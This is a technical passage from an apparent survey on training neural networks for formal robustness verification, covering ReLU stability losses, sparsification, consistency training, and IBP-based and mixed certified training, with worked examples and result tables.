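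Let $l$ and $u$ be the lower and upper bounds on a ReLU's input. The ReLU is stable if both have the same sign, so the natural quantity to maximise is $\operatorname{sign}(u)\cdot\operatorname{sign}(l)$. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, however, so gradient descent cannot use it. Xiao and colleagues replaced it with a smooth loss to minimise:

$$R(l,u) = -\tanh(1 + u\,l).$$

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. If $l$ and $u$ have the same sign, their product is positive and the loss lies between −0.76 and −1. If they have opposite signs, the product is negative and the loss rises towards 1. Its slopes are

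$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial l} = \frac{-u}{\cosh^2(1+ul)}, \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial u} = \frac{-l}{\cosh^2(1+ul)}.$$

Three intervals show how it behaves.

- For $[1,3]$, the product is 3 and the loss is $-\tanh 4 = -0.999$. The slopes are −0.004 and −0.001, so training leaves this stable ReLU almost alone.
- For $[-1,3]$, the product is −3 and the loss is $\tanh 2 = 0.964$. The slopes are −0.212 for $l$ and 0.071 for $u$. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it raises the lower bound three times as strongly as it lowers the upper one. This pushes the ReLU towards being always on, which is the nearer of the two stable states.
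- For $[-5,5]$, the product is −25 and the loss is $\tanh 24$, which is 1 to twenty decimal places. The slopes are about $3 \times 10^{-20}$ in size, and a computer working at normal precision will round them to zero.

The loss therefore has almost no effect on ReLUs whose intervals extend far on both sides of zero. Something else, such as the ℓ1 penalty, has to narrow those intervals first.

During training, $l$ and $u$ come from interval arithmetic, which is fast and has usable gradients. Its bounds are valid, so every unstable ReLU gets a penalty, but they are also loose, so some stable ReLUs get one too, which restricts the network for no benefit. This made little difference at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, where plain interval arithmetic gave a certified accuracy of 94.32%, practically the same as the tighter version used for the table. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the tighter version gave 89.79%,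 but the plain one gave 85.54%, less than the 86.45% that Xiao and colleagues got without any stability loss.

### Trading accuracy for speed

The weight of the stability loss, meaning the constant that multiplies it, sets the balance between verification speed and accuracy. The network in the last row of the table was trained with a weight of 0.00012. With a weight of 0.0005, the network had 16% as many unstable ReLUs as one trained without the loss, and the verifier was 65 times faster, but standard accuracy was 1.00 percentage point lower.

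The stability loss reduced standard accuracy much more on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. With a radius of 8/255, meaning each colour value may change by up to 8 of its 255 steps, the loss raised certified accuracy from 7.09% to 20.27% but lowered standard accuracy from 50.69% to 40.45%. Certified training gave better results on this task.

The second CIFAR-10 network was not clearly more robust than the first, and it may have been less robust. PGD attacks failed on 31.28% of images for the network trained without the stability loss, so its true robust accuracy is between 7.09% and 31.28%. For the network trained with the loss, the verifier found enough adversarial examples to put the true figure between 20.27% and 22.74%. The loss made the estimate much more precise, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain in proven accuracy mainly to faster verification.

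The number of unstable ReLUs is also an imperfect guide to speed. This network had only 54 per image, about half as many as the MNIST network, but its average solve time was 22.3 seconds. Xiao and colleagues noticed that some queries took a long time despite having few unstable ReLUs, and left the cause an open question.

They also trained a larger network, with four convolutional layers and two fully connected layers of 512 neurons, but certified it on only the first 1,000 test images, mainly because each query took so long to set up. On MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the verifier needed 157 seconds to set up each query and 0.27 seconds to solve it. Running all 10,000 images one after another would have taken 18 days, and 49 days on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Stable ReLUs had made solving so fast that computing the bounds during setup now took most of the time.

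The tighter interval arithmetic did not fit in memory for the larger network, so Xiao and colleagues trained that network with the plain version. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it reached a certified accuracy of 95.60%, slightly better than the small network. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$ it reached only 59.60%, compared with 80.68% for the small network, and the verifier ran out of time on 24% of the images.

### Other penalties and direct changes

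The vanishing gradient has a simple remedy. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, penalises the distance to the nearest stable state,

$$\min\bigl(\max(-l,0),\, \max(u,0)\bigr),$$

averaged over all ReLUs. For $[1,3]$, $[-1,3]$ and $[-5,5]$ this gives 0, 1 and 5. The slope has size 1 for every unstable ReLU, however wide its interval, so the penalty keeps working where the tanh version fades out.

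Tsay's networks are used for optimization. Engineers sometimes train a network to imitate a complicated function and then search for the input that gives the lowest output, for instance to find the cheapest way to run a process. The solver has to find the optimum, whereas a robustness query needs only a lower bound above zero. The ReLUs are encoded the same way for both queries, so unstable ReLUs and loose bounds slow the solver in both cases.

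For this reason, Tsay also adds two penalties that target loose bounds directly. The first is the average width $u - l$ over all neurons. A neuron's interval width is the sum of its inputs' widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight, so widths can compound from layer to layer. The ℓ1 penalty treats all weights alike, but this one penalises a weight more if it widens many later intervals.

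The other penalty measures the error of the solver's linear-programming approximation. Suppose a ReLU has bounds $[-1,3]$ and an input of 0, and the network's output is minus the ReLU's value. The true output is 0. In the linear program, the on-off variable $a$ may take any value between 0 and 1, and the constraints on the ReLU's value $z$ become $z \le 3a$ and $z \le 1-a$. At $a = 1/4$ both allow $z = 0.75$, so the lowest output in the linear program is −0.75. With bounds of $[-5,5]$ the error would be 2.5. Tsay computes this error at training points and adds it to the loss. With each solution, a linear-programming solver also returns how much the optimum would change if each constraint moved slightly, which is enough to compute an approximate gradient. In practice, solving the program for one training point per step was enough.

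Together, the penalties cut solve times by up to four orders of magnitude compared with networks trained without any regularization, with competitive accuracy. However, the ℓ1 penalty alone had already brought a large gain in Xiao and colleagues' experiments.

A training procedure can also stabilise ReLUs by changing them directly, without any penalty. *Training for Verification* (Xu, Mozumder and colleagues, 2024) proposes two ways to do this. Both pause training at regular intervals, estimate each ReLU's bounds, and rank the unstable ReLUs by how close they are to being stable. A ReLU with bounds $[-0.2, 2.2]$ ranks high because a shift of only 0.2 would make it stable.

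- **Bias shaping** changes the biases of the top-ranked neurons. Adding 0.2 to the bias in the example gives $[0, 2.4]$, and the ReLU is always on.
- **Stable pruning** removes the top-ranked neurons. This is more drastic, since the neuron in the example was on for most of its range. The method relies on further training to let the remaining neurons compensate.

The bounds can come from samples or from calculation. Running the network on training images, or on random points near them, takes little compute but may miss an input that switches a ReLU. Interval arithmetic and tighter calculations account for every such input, but they classify some stable ReLUs as unstable. Xu and colleagues combined six such estimators with three methods (the two above and the tanh loss) and tested the 18 combinations with three verifiers and three network architectures. At best, a verifier solved five times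 as many problems or ran 14 times as fast, with no loss of test accuracy and no extra training time. These are the highest figures from many combinations, so a developer who picks one combination in advance should expect smaller gains.

### Stability without computing bounds

Computing bounds during training takes time and memory, and loose bounds can harm training. Liu and colleagues avoid computing bounds by using a method called neuron behaviour consistency. A neuron behaves consistently across two inputs if it is on for both or off for both. The method does the following for each training image $x$.

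1. Pick a random point $x'$ within the radius of $x$.
2. Move $x'$ in ten small steps in the direction that makes the neurons behave less consistently, keeping it within the radius.
3. Adjust the weights so that the network classifies $x$ correctly and its neurons behave more consistently on $x$ and $x'$.

This is adversarial training in which the attack targets the hidden neurons as well as the output. Since consistency is defined as all or nothing, Liu and colleagues replace it with a smooth score. For each hidden layer, they take the cosine similarity between the neurons' inputs on $x$ and on $x'$, which is 1 when the two are proportional. They give more importance to layers with few neurons and subtract a measure of how much the network's output differs.

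Cosine similarity is only a rough substitute. If two neurons have inputs $(0.1, 10)$ on one image and $(-0.1, 10)$ on the other, the similarity is 0.9998, although the first neuron has switched. The method also uses only a single point $x'$, so it cannot establish that a ReLU is stable, and the verifier has to do that.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with the tanh loss on MNIST. They trained both networks at a radius of 0.3 and verified them at three radii on 1,000 test images with α,β-CROWN, the overall winner of recent verification competitions. The limit was 120 seconds per image. These are the results for a network of 171,000 parameters:

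| Radius | Certified accuracy, tanh loss | Certified accuracy, consistency | Stable ReLUs, tanh loss | Stable ReLUs, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96.9% | 97.0% | 65.9% | 86.6% |
| 0.2 | 71.8% | 91.8% | 20.5% | 68.0% |
| 0.3 | 3.9% | 47.4% | 1.4% | 53.9% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the tanh loss's dependence on bounds, which shift when the radius changes. But the network trained with the tanh loss did worst at 0.3, the radius it was trained for, where almost none of its ReLUs were stable. The vanishing gradient may explain the difference better, since intervals are widest at the largest radius.

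The tanh loss can work at this radius, though. Xiao and colleagues' own small network, which also used the ℓ1 penalty and pruning, reached 80.68% with an older verifier and the same time limit, but it was less accurate on normal images (97.33% against 99.2%). Part of the gap in the table therefore probably comes from how each team set up its training.

A higher percentage of stable ReLUs did not always let the verifier prove more. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, a consistency-trained network of the same design had 57.4% stable ReLUs at radius 0.3 and a certified accuracy of 17.4%. The network trained with the tanh loss had 12.6% stable ReLUs and a certified accuracy of 30.0%. On MNIST, a network with 1.9 million parameters had 52.5% stable ReLUs at radius 0.3, but the verifier proved nothing within the time limit. That network had about 48,000 ReLUs, so about 23,000 were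 unstable.

The two methods work well together. Liu and colleagues trained the 1.9-million-parameter network with the tanh loss for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) and then with both methods for another 200. At radius 0.2, certified accuracy rose from 1.5% with the tanh loss alone to 88.5% with both, and standard accuracy fell by half a percentage point.

On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues tuned the methods to nearly equal standard accuracy, which makes the comparison fairer. At a radius of 2/255 and a standard accuracy of about 69%, consistency training certified 46.0% of images and the tanh loss 44.5%, a difference of three images out of 200. At a standard accuracy of 75.0%, consistency training certified 33.0% and the tanh loss 1.5%. PGD attacks succeeded on all but 26.4% of images for the tanh-loss network with 75.0% accuracy, so it was fragile as well as hard to verify.

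### Making a trained network sparse

Sometimes a developer already has a trained network and does not want to repeat the training. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*, make such a network sparse one layer at a time. For each layer, they look for new weights and biases with the smallest possible sum of absolute values, under three conditions that must hold for every image in a validation set:

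- Every ReLU in this layer and later ones stays in the same on or off state.
- The outputs of the layer stay within a chosen tolerance of their old values.
- The correct class still wins, if desired by a fixed margin.

With the ReLU states fixed, all later values depend linearly on the layer's new weights, so one linear program finds the best solution. The procedure then freezes the layer and moves on to the next. The whole process took between 40 seconds and about ten minutes on a laptop for networks ranging from two layers of 50 neurons to eight layers of 200.

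The conditions apply only to the validation images themselves (200 for MNIST). They don't cover other images or the box around each image, so a verifier is still necessary, despite the promise of "hard robustness guarantees" in the paper's full title.

ERAN, an incomplete verifier, did much better on the sparse networks. On a network with eight layers of 200 neurons, at a radius of 0.01, it proved robustness for 80% of test images, up from 22.5%. Baninajjar and colleagues report gains of up to 76 times, but that largest gain was a rise from 1 proved image to 76, out of 200. At a radius of 0.05, ERAN proved robustness for at most one image on the largest network, sparse or not.

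Removing only the smallest weights did not have this effect. Baninajjar and colleagues tested networks from which other researchers had removed between 10% and 90% of the weights in this way, and ERAN verified none of them more easily than the original. Xiao and colleagues did have success with removing small weights, but they used a different kind of verifier. ERAN depends on tight bounds, which the smallest weights affect little, while a complete verifier also benefits from having fewer terms to handle.

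The effect on accuracy varied. For networks that detect epileptic seizures, trained separately for each of 23 patients, average accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.5%. For networks that detect irregular heartbeats, it rose slightly, from 91.5% to 92.0%. A looser tolerance gives sparser networks, but the loosest setting reduced the largest MNIST network's accuracy from above 90% to 80%.

Baninajjar and colleagues also ran a complete verifier, Marabou, on the smallest MNIST network before and after the change. Each of the 1,800 queries tested whether a given wrong class could win for a given image, with a limit of ten minutes per query. Timeouts fell from 954 to 288. In 269 queries, the sparse network was provably robust and the original provably was not. This helps anyone who deploys the sparse network, but it also shows that a proof about one network may tell us little about the other, even when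 both classify every validation image the same way.

### Finding stable ReLUs without changing the network

Sometimes nobody is allowed to change the network, for example because a regulator has already approved it. In *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out that training for stability does not help in such cases, because it produces a different network from the one that needs verifying. Their verifier, VeriStable, instead looks for stable ReLUs during the search.

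When a verifier splits a ReLU into an on case and an off case, each case covers only part of the input set, so some ReLUs that were unstable on the whole set may be stable on that part. VeriStable picks up to 64 undecided ReLUs whose bounds are close to zero and uses a solver to tighten those bounds. If a ReLU turns out to be stable, the verifier no longer has to split it in that branch.

Duong and colleagues tested this on 51 hard MNIST problems with a limit of 900 seconds. They had excluded every problem that either of two leading verifiers could solve in 200 seconds, as well as 39 that no verifier in the study could solve. NeuralSAT, the verifier they built on, solved 4 of the 51. Adding the search for stable ReLUs raised this to 6, while exploring many branches in parallel raised it to 14. The two together solved 38. Adding restarts, which abandon an unpromising search but keep the information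 gained from it, raised the total to 48. Stability helped much more when combined with parallel search than it did alone, because it leaves fewer branches to explore.

A developer can use both approaches, training a network for stability and then verifying it with a program like VeriStable. If the trained network is the one that will be deployed, the objection about verifying a different network does not apply.

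### Choosing the weight of the loss

No single weight on the ReLU stability loss suits every task. Xiao and colleagues searched for one separately in each setting and chose about 0.0001 on MNIST and 0.001 to 0.002 on CIFAR-10. The right weight also depends on how the loss is written. Xu and colleagues sum it over all ReLUs, while Tsay averages it, so for a network with 4,800 ReLUs, a weight of 0.00012 on the sum is equivalent to about 0.58 on the average.

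Liu and colleagues' results for a small CIFAR-10 network illustrate such a search. The weight here multiplies the consistency score, and each column covers 50 queries at a radius of 2/255.

| Weight | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 76.0% | 72.2% | 70.0% | 67.1% | 66.0% |
| Certified accuracy | 0% | 22% | 34% | 32% | 32% |
| Stable ReLUs | 4.8% | 42.1% | 60.9% | 71.8% | 74.3% |
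| Average time | 44.4 s | 45.4 s | 39.9 s | 23.7 s | 19.4 s |

Raising the weight to 3 lowered accuracy but increased the number of images certified. Raising it further to 9 made verification faster, but accuracy fell another four points and no more images were certified. A developer who looked only at stable ReLUs or verification time would still have chosen 9.

A reasonable procedure is to start with sparsity, because it has the smallest drawbacks, and raise the ℓ1 penalty until accuracy on held-out images begins to fall. The next step is to train several networks with increasing weights on the stability loss, verify them all on the same held-out images, and choose the one with the highest certified accuracy among those accurate enough for the task. The test images should not be used to make this choice, because that would inflate the final figures.

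### Signs of failure

Training for ReLU stability can cause neurons to die. A ReLU that is off for every input counts as stable, so training can lower the stability loss by switching neurons off permanently. A dead neuron contributes nothing to the output, and the classification loss gives it no gradient that could revive it. Xiao and colleagues warn that too much weight on the stability loss may limit what the network can represent and lower both its true robust accuracy and its certified accuracy. It helps to count the ReLUs that are off on every training image separately from those that are always on. If the number that are always off rises while training accuracy falls, the weight is too high.

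Timeouts can point to the opposite problem. The gap between certified accuracy and the share of images for which the verifier found no adversarial example consists of images on which it ran out of time. For Xiao and colleagues' larger MNIST network at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, certified accuracy was 59.6% and that share was 83.7%. With such a wide gap, more stability, tighter bounds during training or a smaller network may help. The CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 lacked robustness instead. Its gap was only 2.5 points, so making it even easier to verify could hardly have raised its certified accuracy.

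Gains at one radius can also disappear at another. Liu and colleagues' consistency-trained network fell from 97.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.1 to 47.4% at 0.3, and the network trained with the tanh loss fell much further. Developers should therefore verify at every radius they care about. This matters especially for explanation queries, which need a radius large enough for the prediction to change, because many ReLUs that were stable in a small box around the input may well be unstable in a larger one.

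## Training directly on proved bounds

The ReLU stability loss puts interval bounds on the hidden neurons, but the network still learns its robustness from attacks. Certified training bounds the output and computes the loss from those bounds. This gives an upper limit on the loss at any input in the box, so lowering it makes the network more robust and its robustness easier to prove.

### The IBP loss

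Let $x$ be a training image of class $y$, and let $f_i$ be the network's score for class $i$. The margin over class $i$ at an input $x'$ is $m_i(x') = f_y(x') - f_i(x')$, and the network is robust on the box around $x$ if every margin stays positive there. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, depends only on the margins. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write it as

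$$L(m) = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{-m_i}\Bigr).$$

Ideally, training would minimise the largest value of this loss over the box. Computing that value exactly is as hard as verification, as De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, points out, so every practical method approximates it. Adversarial training uses the loss at the one input $x_{\text{adv}}$ that an attack found, which can only be too low. IBP training uses interval arithmetic to compute a lower limit $\underline m_i$ for each margin and puts these limits into the loss:

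$$L_{\text{IBP}} = L(\underline m) = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{-\underline m_i}\Bigr) \;\ge\; \max_{x'} L(m(x')).$$

The inequality holds because lowering any margin raises the loss. If $L_{\text{IBP}}$ is below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, each term in the sum is below 1, so every $\underline m_i$ is positive, which proves the image robust.

Merging the subtraction into the last layer before computing bounds can give a tighter lower bound on the margin $f_y - f_i$, so implementations usually do this. Suppose a hidden neuron $h$ lies in $[0,1]$ and the two scores are $f_y = 2h$ and $f_i = h$. Subtracting the highest $f_i$ from the lowest $f_y$ gives a bound of $0 - 1 = -1$. If the subtraction is merged first, the margin is $h$ and the bound is 0.

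### The training procedure

At full radius, the intervals of an untrained network are so wide that the easiest way to lower the loss may be to give every image the same class. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021), some MNIST runs ended with a certified accuracy of 11.3%, which a network gets by classifying every image as a 1. To avoid this, training starts with easy conditions and makes them harder. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes the current procedure.

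1. Start from small random weights, scaled so that the intervals do not grow explosively from layer to layer.
2. Train for a few epochs on the ordinary loss. This is the warm-up.
3. Raise $\varepsilon$ from 0 to its full value over many epochs, exponentially for the first quarter of them and linearly after that. This is the ramp-up. In plain IBP training, the loss can shift at the same time from ordinary to certified, as $\kappa L(m(x)) + (1-\kappa) L_{\text{IBP}}$ with $\kappa$ falling from 1 towards 0.
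4. Continue at the full $\varepsilon$ while lowering the learning rate.
5. Verify the finished network. Try cheap bounds first, and run branch and bound on the images they leave undecided.

Early training schedules were long. Jovanović and colleagues used 3,200 epochs for CIFAR-10, including 320 of warm-up and 1,600 of ramp-up. Better starting weights and batch normalisation, which rescales the values entering each ReLU, have since shortened the schedule. Published settings are easy to misread because papers use these terms differently. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) calls the third step the warm-up.

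### Why the loosest bounds train best

Several methods give tighter bounds than interval arithmetic on ordinary networks. CROWN encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. For inputs in $[l,u]$, the upper line joins $(l,0)$ to $(u,u)$, and the lower line is either zero or the input itself, whichever fits better. CROWN then substitutes these lines backwards through the layers until every bound is a formula in the network's input, so the bounds can account for two neurons depending on the same pixel. DeepZ uses the same upper line with a parallel lower line. hBox uses intervals for unstable ReLUs and exact formulas for everything else. CROWN-IBP saves time by using intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN only for the output.

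One would expect tighter bounds to train better networks. Jovanović and colleagues used each method to train the same small convolutional network on MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, then certified each trained network with the method used to train it. They measured each method's tightness on an ordinarily trained network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Loss continuous? | Low sensitivity? | Certified accuracy |
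|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% |

IBP gave the best result even though its bounds are the loosest. Because hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network, the best possible hBox network must certify at least as many images as the best possible IBP network, but gradient descent evidently fails to find that hBox network. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this failure to two properties of the loss.

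The first is continuity. Take an input $x$ in $[-1,1]$, one adjustable bias $w$, and the output $\max(x+w, 0) + 1$. For any $w$ up to 1, the lowest possible output is 1, and interval arithmetic gives exactly this limit. CROWN chooses its lower line according to the sign of $w$. For $w \le 0$ it uses zero and also gets 1, but for $w > 0$ it uses $x + w$ and gets a lower limit of only $w$. The limit therefore drops from 1 to 0 as $w$ passes zero. Suppose training has to raise this limit and $w$ is 0.1. The slope is +1, so gradient descent increases $w$ and must reach $w = 1$ to bring the limit up to 1. Decreasing $w$ by 0.1 would also raise the limit to 1, but the slope at 0.1 doesn't reflect the jump at zero. A large network has many such jumps.

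The second property is sensitivity, which is how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. The slope of DeepZ's lines is $u/(u-l)$, and both $l$ and $u$ depend on earlier weights, so each layer nests these fractions inside others. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the output bound can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000 in the size of a step in the first layer's weights, according to a formula from Jovanović and colleagues. This is a worst case, but functions of this kind can have many local optima where training gets stuck. The corresponding IBP bound is piecewise linear in the step size.

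The table fits this account but does not prove it, since the methods also differ in other ways. Jovanović and colleagues ran a more controlled test using IBP with deliberately widened intervals. Widening the intervals by a constant amount before every ReLU gave a certified accuracy of 80.0%. The researchers then made the widening smaller but let it jump as the weights changed. Certified accuracy rose to 81.8% with few jumps, because the intervals were tighter, but fell to 57.0% with the most jumps. When the widening was very slight, the jumps made no clear difference.

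Whether the puzzle appears also depends on the radius. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, DeepZ did slightly better than IBP on the same network (94.9% against 94.6%).

Smoothing the loss should help if the jumps are the problem. In 2024, Balauca and colleagues proposed Gaussian loss smoothing, which minimises the average loss over weights with a little random noise added. In the example above, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 changes the slope at $w = 0.1$ from +1 to about −1.07, which points towards the nearby region of higher loss. Estimating the average well can take many evaluations of the loss, though. Training with tight bounds worked better with smoothing than without, but in 2025 Mao and colleagues, including Balauca, still called IBP the most effective choice for training.

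### What interval bounds can express

In principle, IBP's looseness puts at most a mild limit on which functions a network can learn while keeping its intervals tight. Jovanović and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Baader and colleagues that for any continuous function, there is a network that approximates it as closely as desired and has equally close interval bounds.

But the proof lets one choose the network to suit the function and accepts a small error. Without that freedom, interval analysis is more limited. Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in 2021 that for any network classifying three points, there is a valid robustness specification over those points that interval analysis cannot prove. A network can compute the larger of two numbers as $\max(a,b) = b + \max(a-b, 0)$, but for $a$ and $b$ in $[0,1]$, interval analysis gives the range $[0,2]$, while the true value never exceeds 1. Baader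 and colleagues showed in 2024 that no ReLU network for this function has exact bounds on every box, even with the tightest method that approximates ReLUs one at a time. They also found that methods tighter than IBP can give exact bounds for more functions of a single variable.

These results are a reason to use tighter bounds, but networks are easier to train with IBP. In practice, the more immediate problem with IBP training is that it restricts the weights too much. The weights must stay small to keep the intervals narrow, and this lowers standard accuracy.

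### Mixing bounds with attacks

CROWN-IBP training tries to get tight bounds early and an easy loss later. It puts a weighted average of two lower limits into the loss,

$$L\bigl(\beta\,\underline m_{\text{CROWN-IBP}} + (1-\beta)\,\underline m_{\text{IBP}}\bigr),$$

and lowers $\beta$ from 1 to 0 during the ramp-up. In the experiments of Jovanović and colleagues at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, this beat IBP on a fully connected MNIST network (77.9% against 74.0%) and practically tied with it on the convolutional one.

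More recent methods mix interval bounds with attacks. An attack underestimates the worst-case loss and IBP overestimates it, so a value between the two may be more useful than either. This value is no longer a guaranteed upper bound, but the proofs are still valid because the verifier produces them after training.

SABR, which Müller and colleagues published in 2023, applies IBP to a small box around an adversarial example. A setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 controls the size of the box.

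1. Run an attack to find a bad input $x_{\text{adv}}$ in the full box.
2. Move it towards $x$, if necessary, until a box of radius $\lambda\varepsilon$ around it fits inside the full box.
3. Compute the IBP loss on the small box.

For a pixel of value 0.5 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, an attack might find 0.6. The small box is then centred at 0.56 and covers 0.52 to 0.60. The intervals start at 40% of their usual width, so they restrict the weights much less. A worse input might lie outside the small box, and the loss would not account for it.

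De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, showed that simple weighted averages work about as well. MTL-IBP averages the two losses, and CC-IBP averages the margins before computing a single loss:

$$L_{\text{MTL}} = (1-\alpha)\,L(m(x_{\text{adv}})) + \alpha\,L(\underline m), \qquad L_{\text{CC}} = L\bigl((1-\alpha)\,m(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\,\underline m\bigr).$$

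Both reduce to adversarial training when $\alpha = 0$ and to IBP training when $\alpha = 1$. Unlike $\kappa$ and $\beta$, $\alpha$ stays constant throughout training.

Suppose there are two classes, the attack lowers the margin to 2, and the interval lower limit is −3. The network withstands this attack, but IBP cannot prove it robust. The attack loss is $\log(1+e^{-2}) = 0.127$ and the bound loss is $\log(1+e^{3}) = 3.049$. The table shows the MTL-IBP loss for two values of $\alpha$ and the size of its slope with respect to each margin, which determines how strongly training pushes that margin up.

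| | $\alpha = 0.01$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Attack part of the loss | 0.126 | 0.063 |
| Bound part of the loss | 0.030 | 1.524 |
| MTL-IBP loss | 0.156 | 1.588 |
| Slope for the attack margin | 0.118 | 0.060 |
| Slope for the interval limit | 0.010 | 0.476 |

At $\alpha = 0.01$, the gradient of the training loss is about 12 times as large for the attack margin as for the interval limit. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the two losses have equal weight, but the gradient is 8 times as large for the interval limit because the loss is steeper where the margin is worse.

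CC-IBP instead combines the margins into one, so with two classes its slopes are always in the ratio $1-\alpha$ to $\alpha$, which is 99 to 1 for the first column and 1 to 1 for the second. Its losses are also lower, at 0.133 and 0.974. The same $\alpha$ therefore has a stronger effect on the bounds in MTL-IBP. This agrees with De Palma and colleagues, who observed that standard accuracy falls more sharply with $\alpha$ for MTL-IBP than for CC-IBP.

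The most accurate approximation of the true worst-case loss does not necessarily make the best training loss. De Palma and colleagues compared values of $\alpha$ on held-out CIFAR-10 images, using branch and bound to estimate the worst case. The networks with the best balance of ordinary and worst-case loss were trained with a mixed loss that overestimated the worst-case loss at a radius of 2/255 and underestimated it at 8/255. They conclude that the ability to move gradually between the two extremes matters more than the exact formula. The newest variants keep the bound term and add guidance from a second network trained against attacks.

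### Proving robustness with a different method

A network trained on one kind of bound can be very hard to certify with another. Jovanović and colleagues certified their MNIST networks with every method. These are the results for the convolutional network at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. (The paper's own table appears to have the headings for CROWN and DeepZ swapped, and the figures below are arranged to agree with its main results.)

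| Trained with | Certified with IBP | Certified with CROWN | Certified with DeepZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 86.8% | 46.7% | 12.4% |
| CROWN | 0% | 70.2% | 65.2% |
| DeepZ | 0.4% | 74.0% | 69.8% |

As expected, IBP fails on networks trained with tighter bounds. CROWN and DeepZ also fail on many images that IBP can certify, because their bounds are tighter than IBP's on most networks but not on every neuron. In the one-neuron example with $w = 0.1$, interval arithmetic gave the exact minimum of 1, while CROWN gave 0.1. IBP training adjusts the weights until interval bounds work well, which may not help the other methods.

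The simplest remedy is to compute both IBP and CROWN bounds and keep the higher of the two lower bounds on each margin, since both are valid. Branch and bound can then be run on the images that remain unverified.

The verifier also affects which network looks best. Kaulen and colleagues retrained CIFAR-10 networks with published settings for a radius of 2/255. CROWN certified 53.2% of images for IBP, 50.1% for MTL-IBP and 46.3% for SABR. Complete verifiers give a different order. The original publications report 63.2% for MTL-IBP and 62.8% for SABR, while Mao and colleagues report 56.0% for IBP. Networks trained with the mixed losses are harder to verify, so their advantage appears only with a strong verifier.

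Developers should therefore choose the settings using the verifier that will produce the final proofs. Networks checked with a weaker verifier need a larger $\alpha$. Running a complete verifier on every candidate is slow, so Kaulen and colleagues first narrowed down the candidates with CROWN. This worked well at 8/255, where the best MTL-IBP networks ranked almost identically under both kinds of verifier (a rank correlation of 0.98), but at 2/255 the correlation was only 0.33. Shortening the time limit was a safer way to save time. Cutting it from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 did not change which networks came out best.

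### Which settings matter most

Kaulen and colleagues varied all the main settings together and estimated how much of the variation in results each one explained. For MTL-IBP, $\alpha$ was very important on every task, as were the size of the small box for SABR and the weight $\kappa$ on the ordinary loss for plain IBP. Several later methods had dropped $\kappa$.

Good values of $\alpha$ differ widely between tasks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, De Palma and colleagues found that values near 0.5 gave the best balance for both MTL-IBP and CC-IBP. At 2/255, the best values were around 0.01 for CC-IBP and between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP. A search should therefore use multiples, such as 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01, rather than equal steps. Such small values can still have an effect because interval limits can be very low. With a limit of −300, for example, an $\alpha$ of 0.001 adds 0.3 to the loss.

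If $\alpha$ is too small, the network withstands attacks on many more images than the verifier can certify. With adversarial training, where $\alpha$ is zero, Mao and colleagues' network withstood attacks on 72.4% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, but their verifier could not certify any of the first ten in 1,000 seconds each. If $\alpha$ is too large, this gap almost disappears, but accuracy is low. Their IBP network withstood attacks on 56.1% of images and the verifier certified 56.0%, so a better verifier could hardly have helped. Its standard accuracy was 67.5%, compared with 78.8% for MTL-IBP, which also certified more images. The size of the small box in SABR can be judged in the same way.

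The training radius can differ from the verification radius. A larger training radius often raises certified accuracy and lowers standard accuracy. Jovanović and colleagues got their best IBP results for MNIST tests at radius 0.1 by training at 0.2. The attack can also have its own radius, which was another influential setting for MTL-IBP and SABR.

The best warm-up and ramp-up lengths vary. More warm-up epochs than usual improved MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. For SABR, a longer ramp-up helped on CIFAR-10, but a shorter one was better on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. If the network starts to give every image the same class as $\varepsilon$ rises, a slower ramp-up is a sensible first thing to try.

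Some poor results come from overfitting or programming errors. Mao and colleagues found that networks trained with published settings often did much better on training images than on new ones, and they increased the ℓ1 penalty until accuracy on the two sets roughly matched. They also found mistakes in how existing programs handled batch normalisation. Some used different rescaling averages for the ordinary and robust parts of the loss, so the two parts effectively measured different networks. Mao and colleagues instead set the averages once per batch, from the unperturbed images, and used them for the attack, the bounds and the ordinary loss.

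## Building binarized and logic-gate networks for SAT solvers

A network produced by certified training still computes with real numbers, so a complete verifier has to combine a search over cases with arithmetic. In a binarized network, every hidden neuron outputs 0 or 1 and every weight is −1 or +1, or 0 if the network is sparse. A query about the network can therefore be written as a Boolean formula for a SAT solver. This also avoids the floating-point rounding errors that can undermine proofs about real-valued networks.

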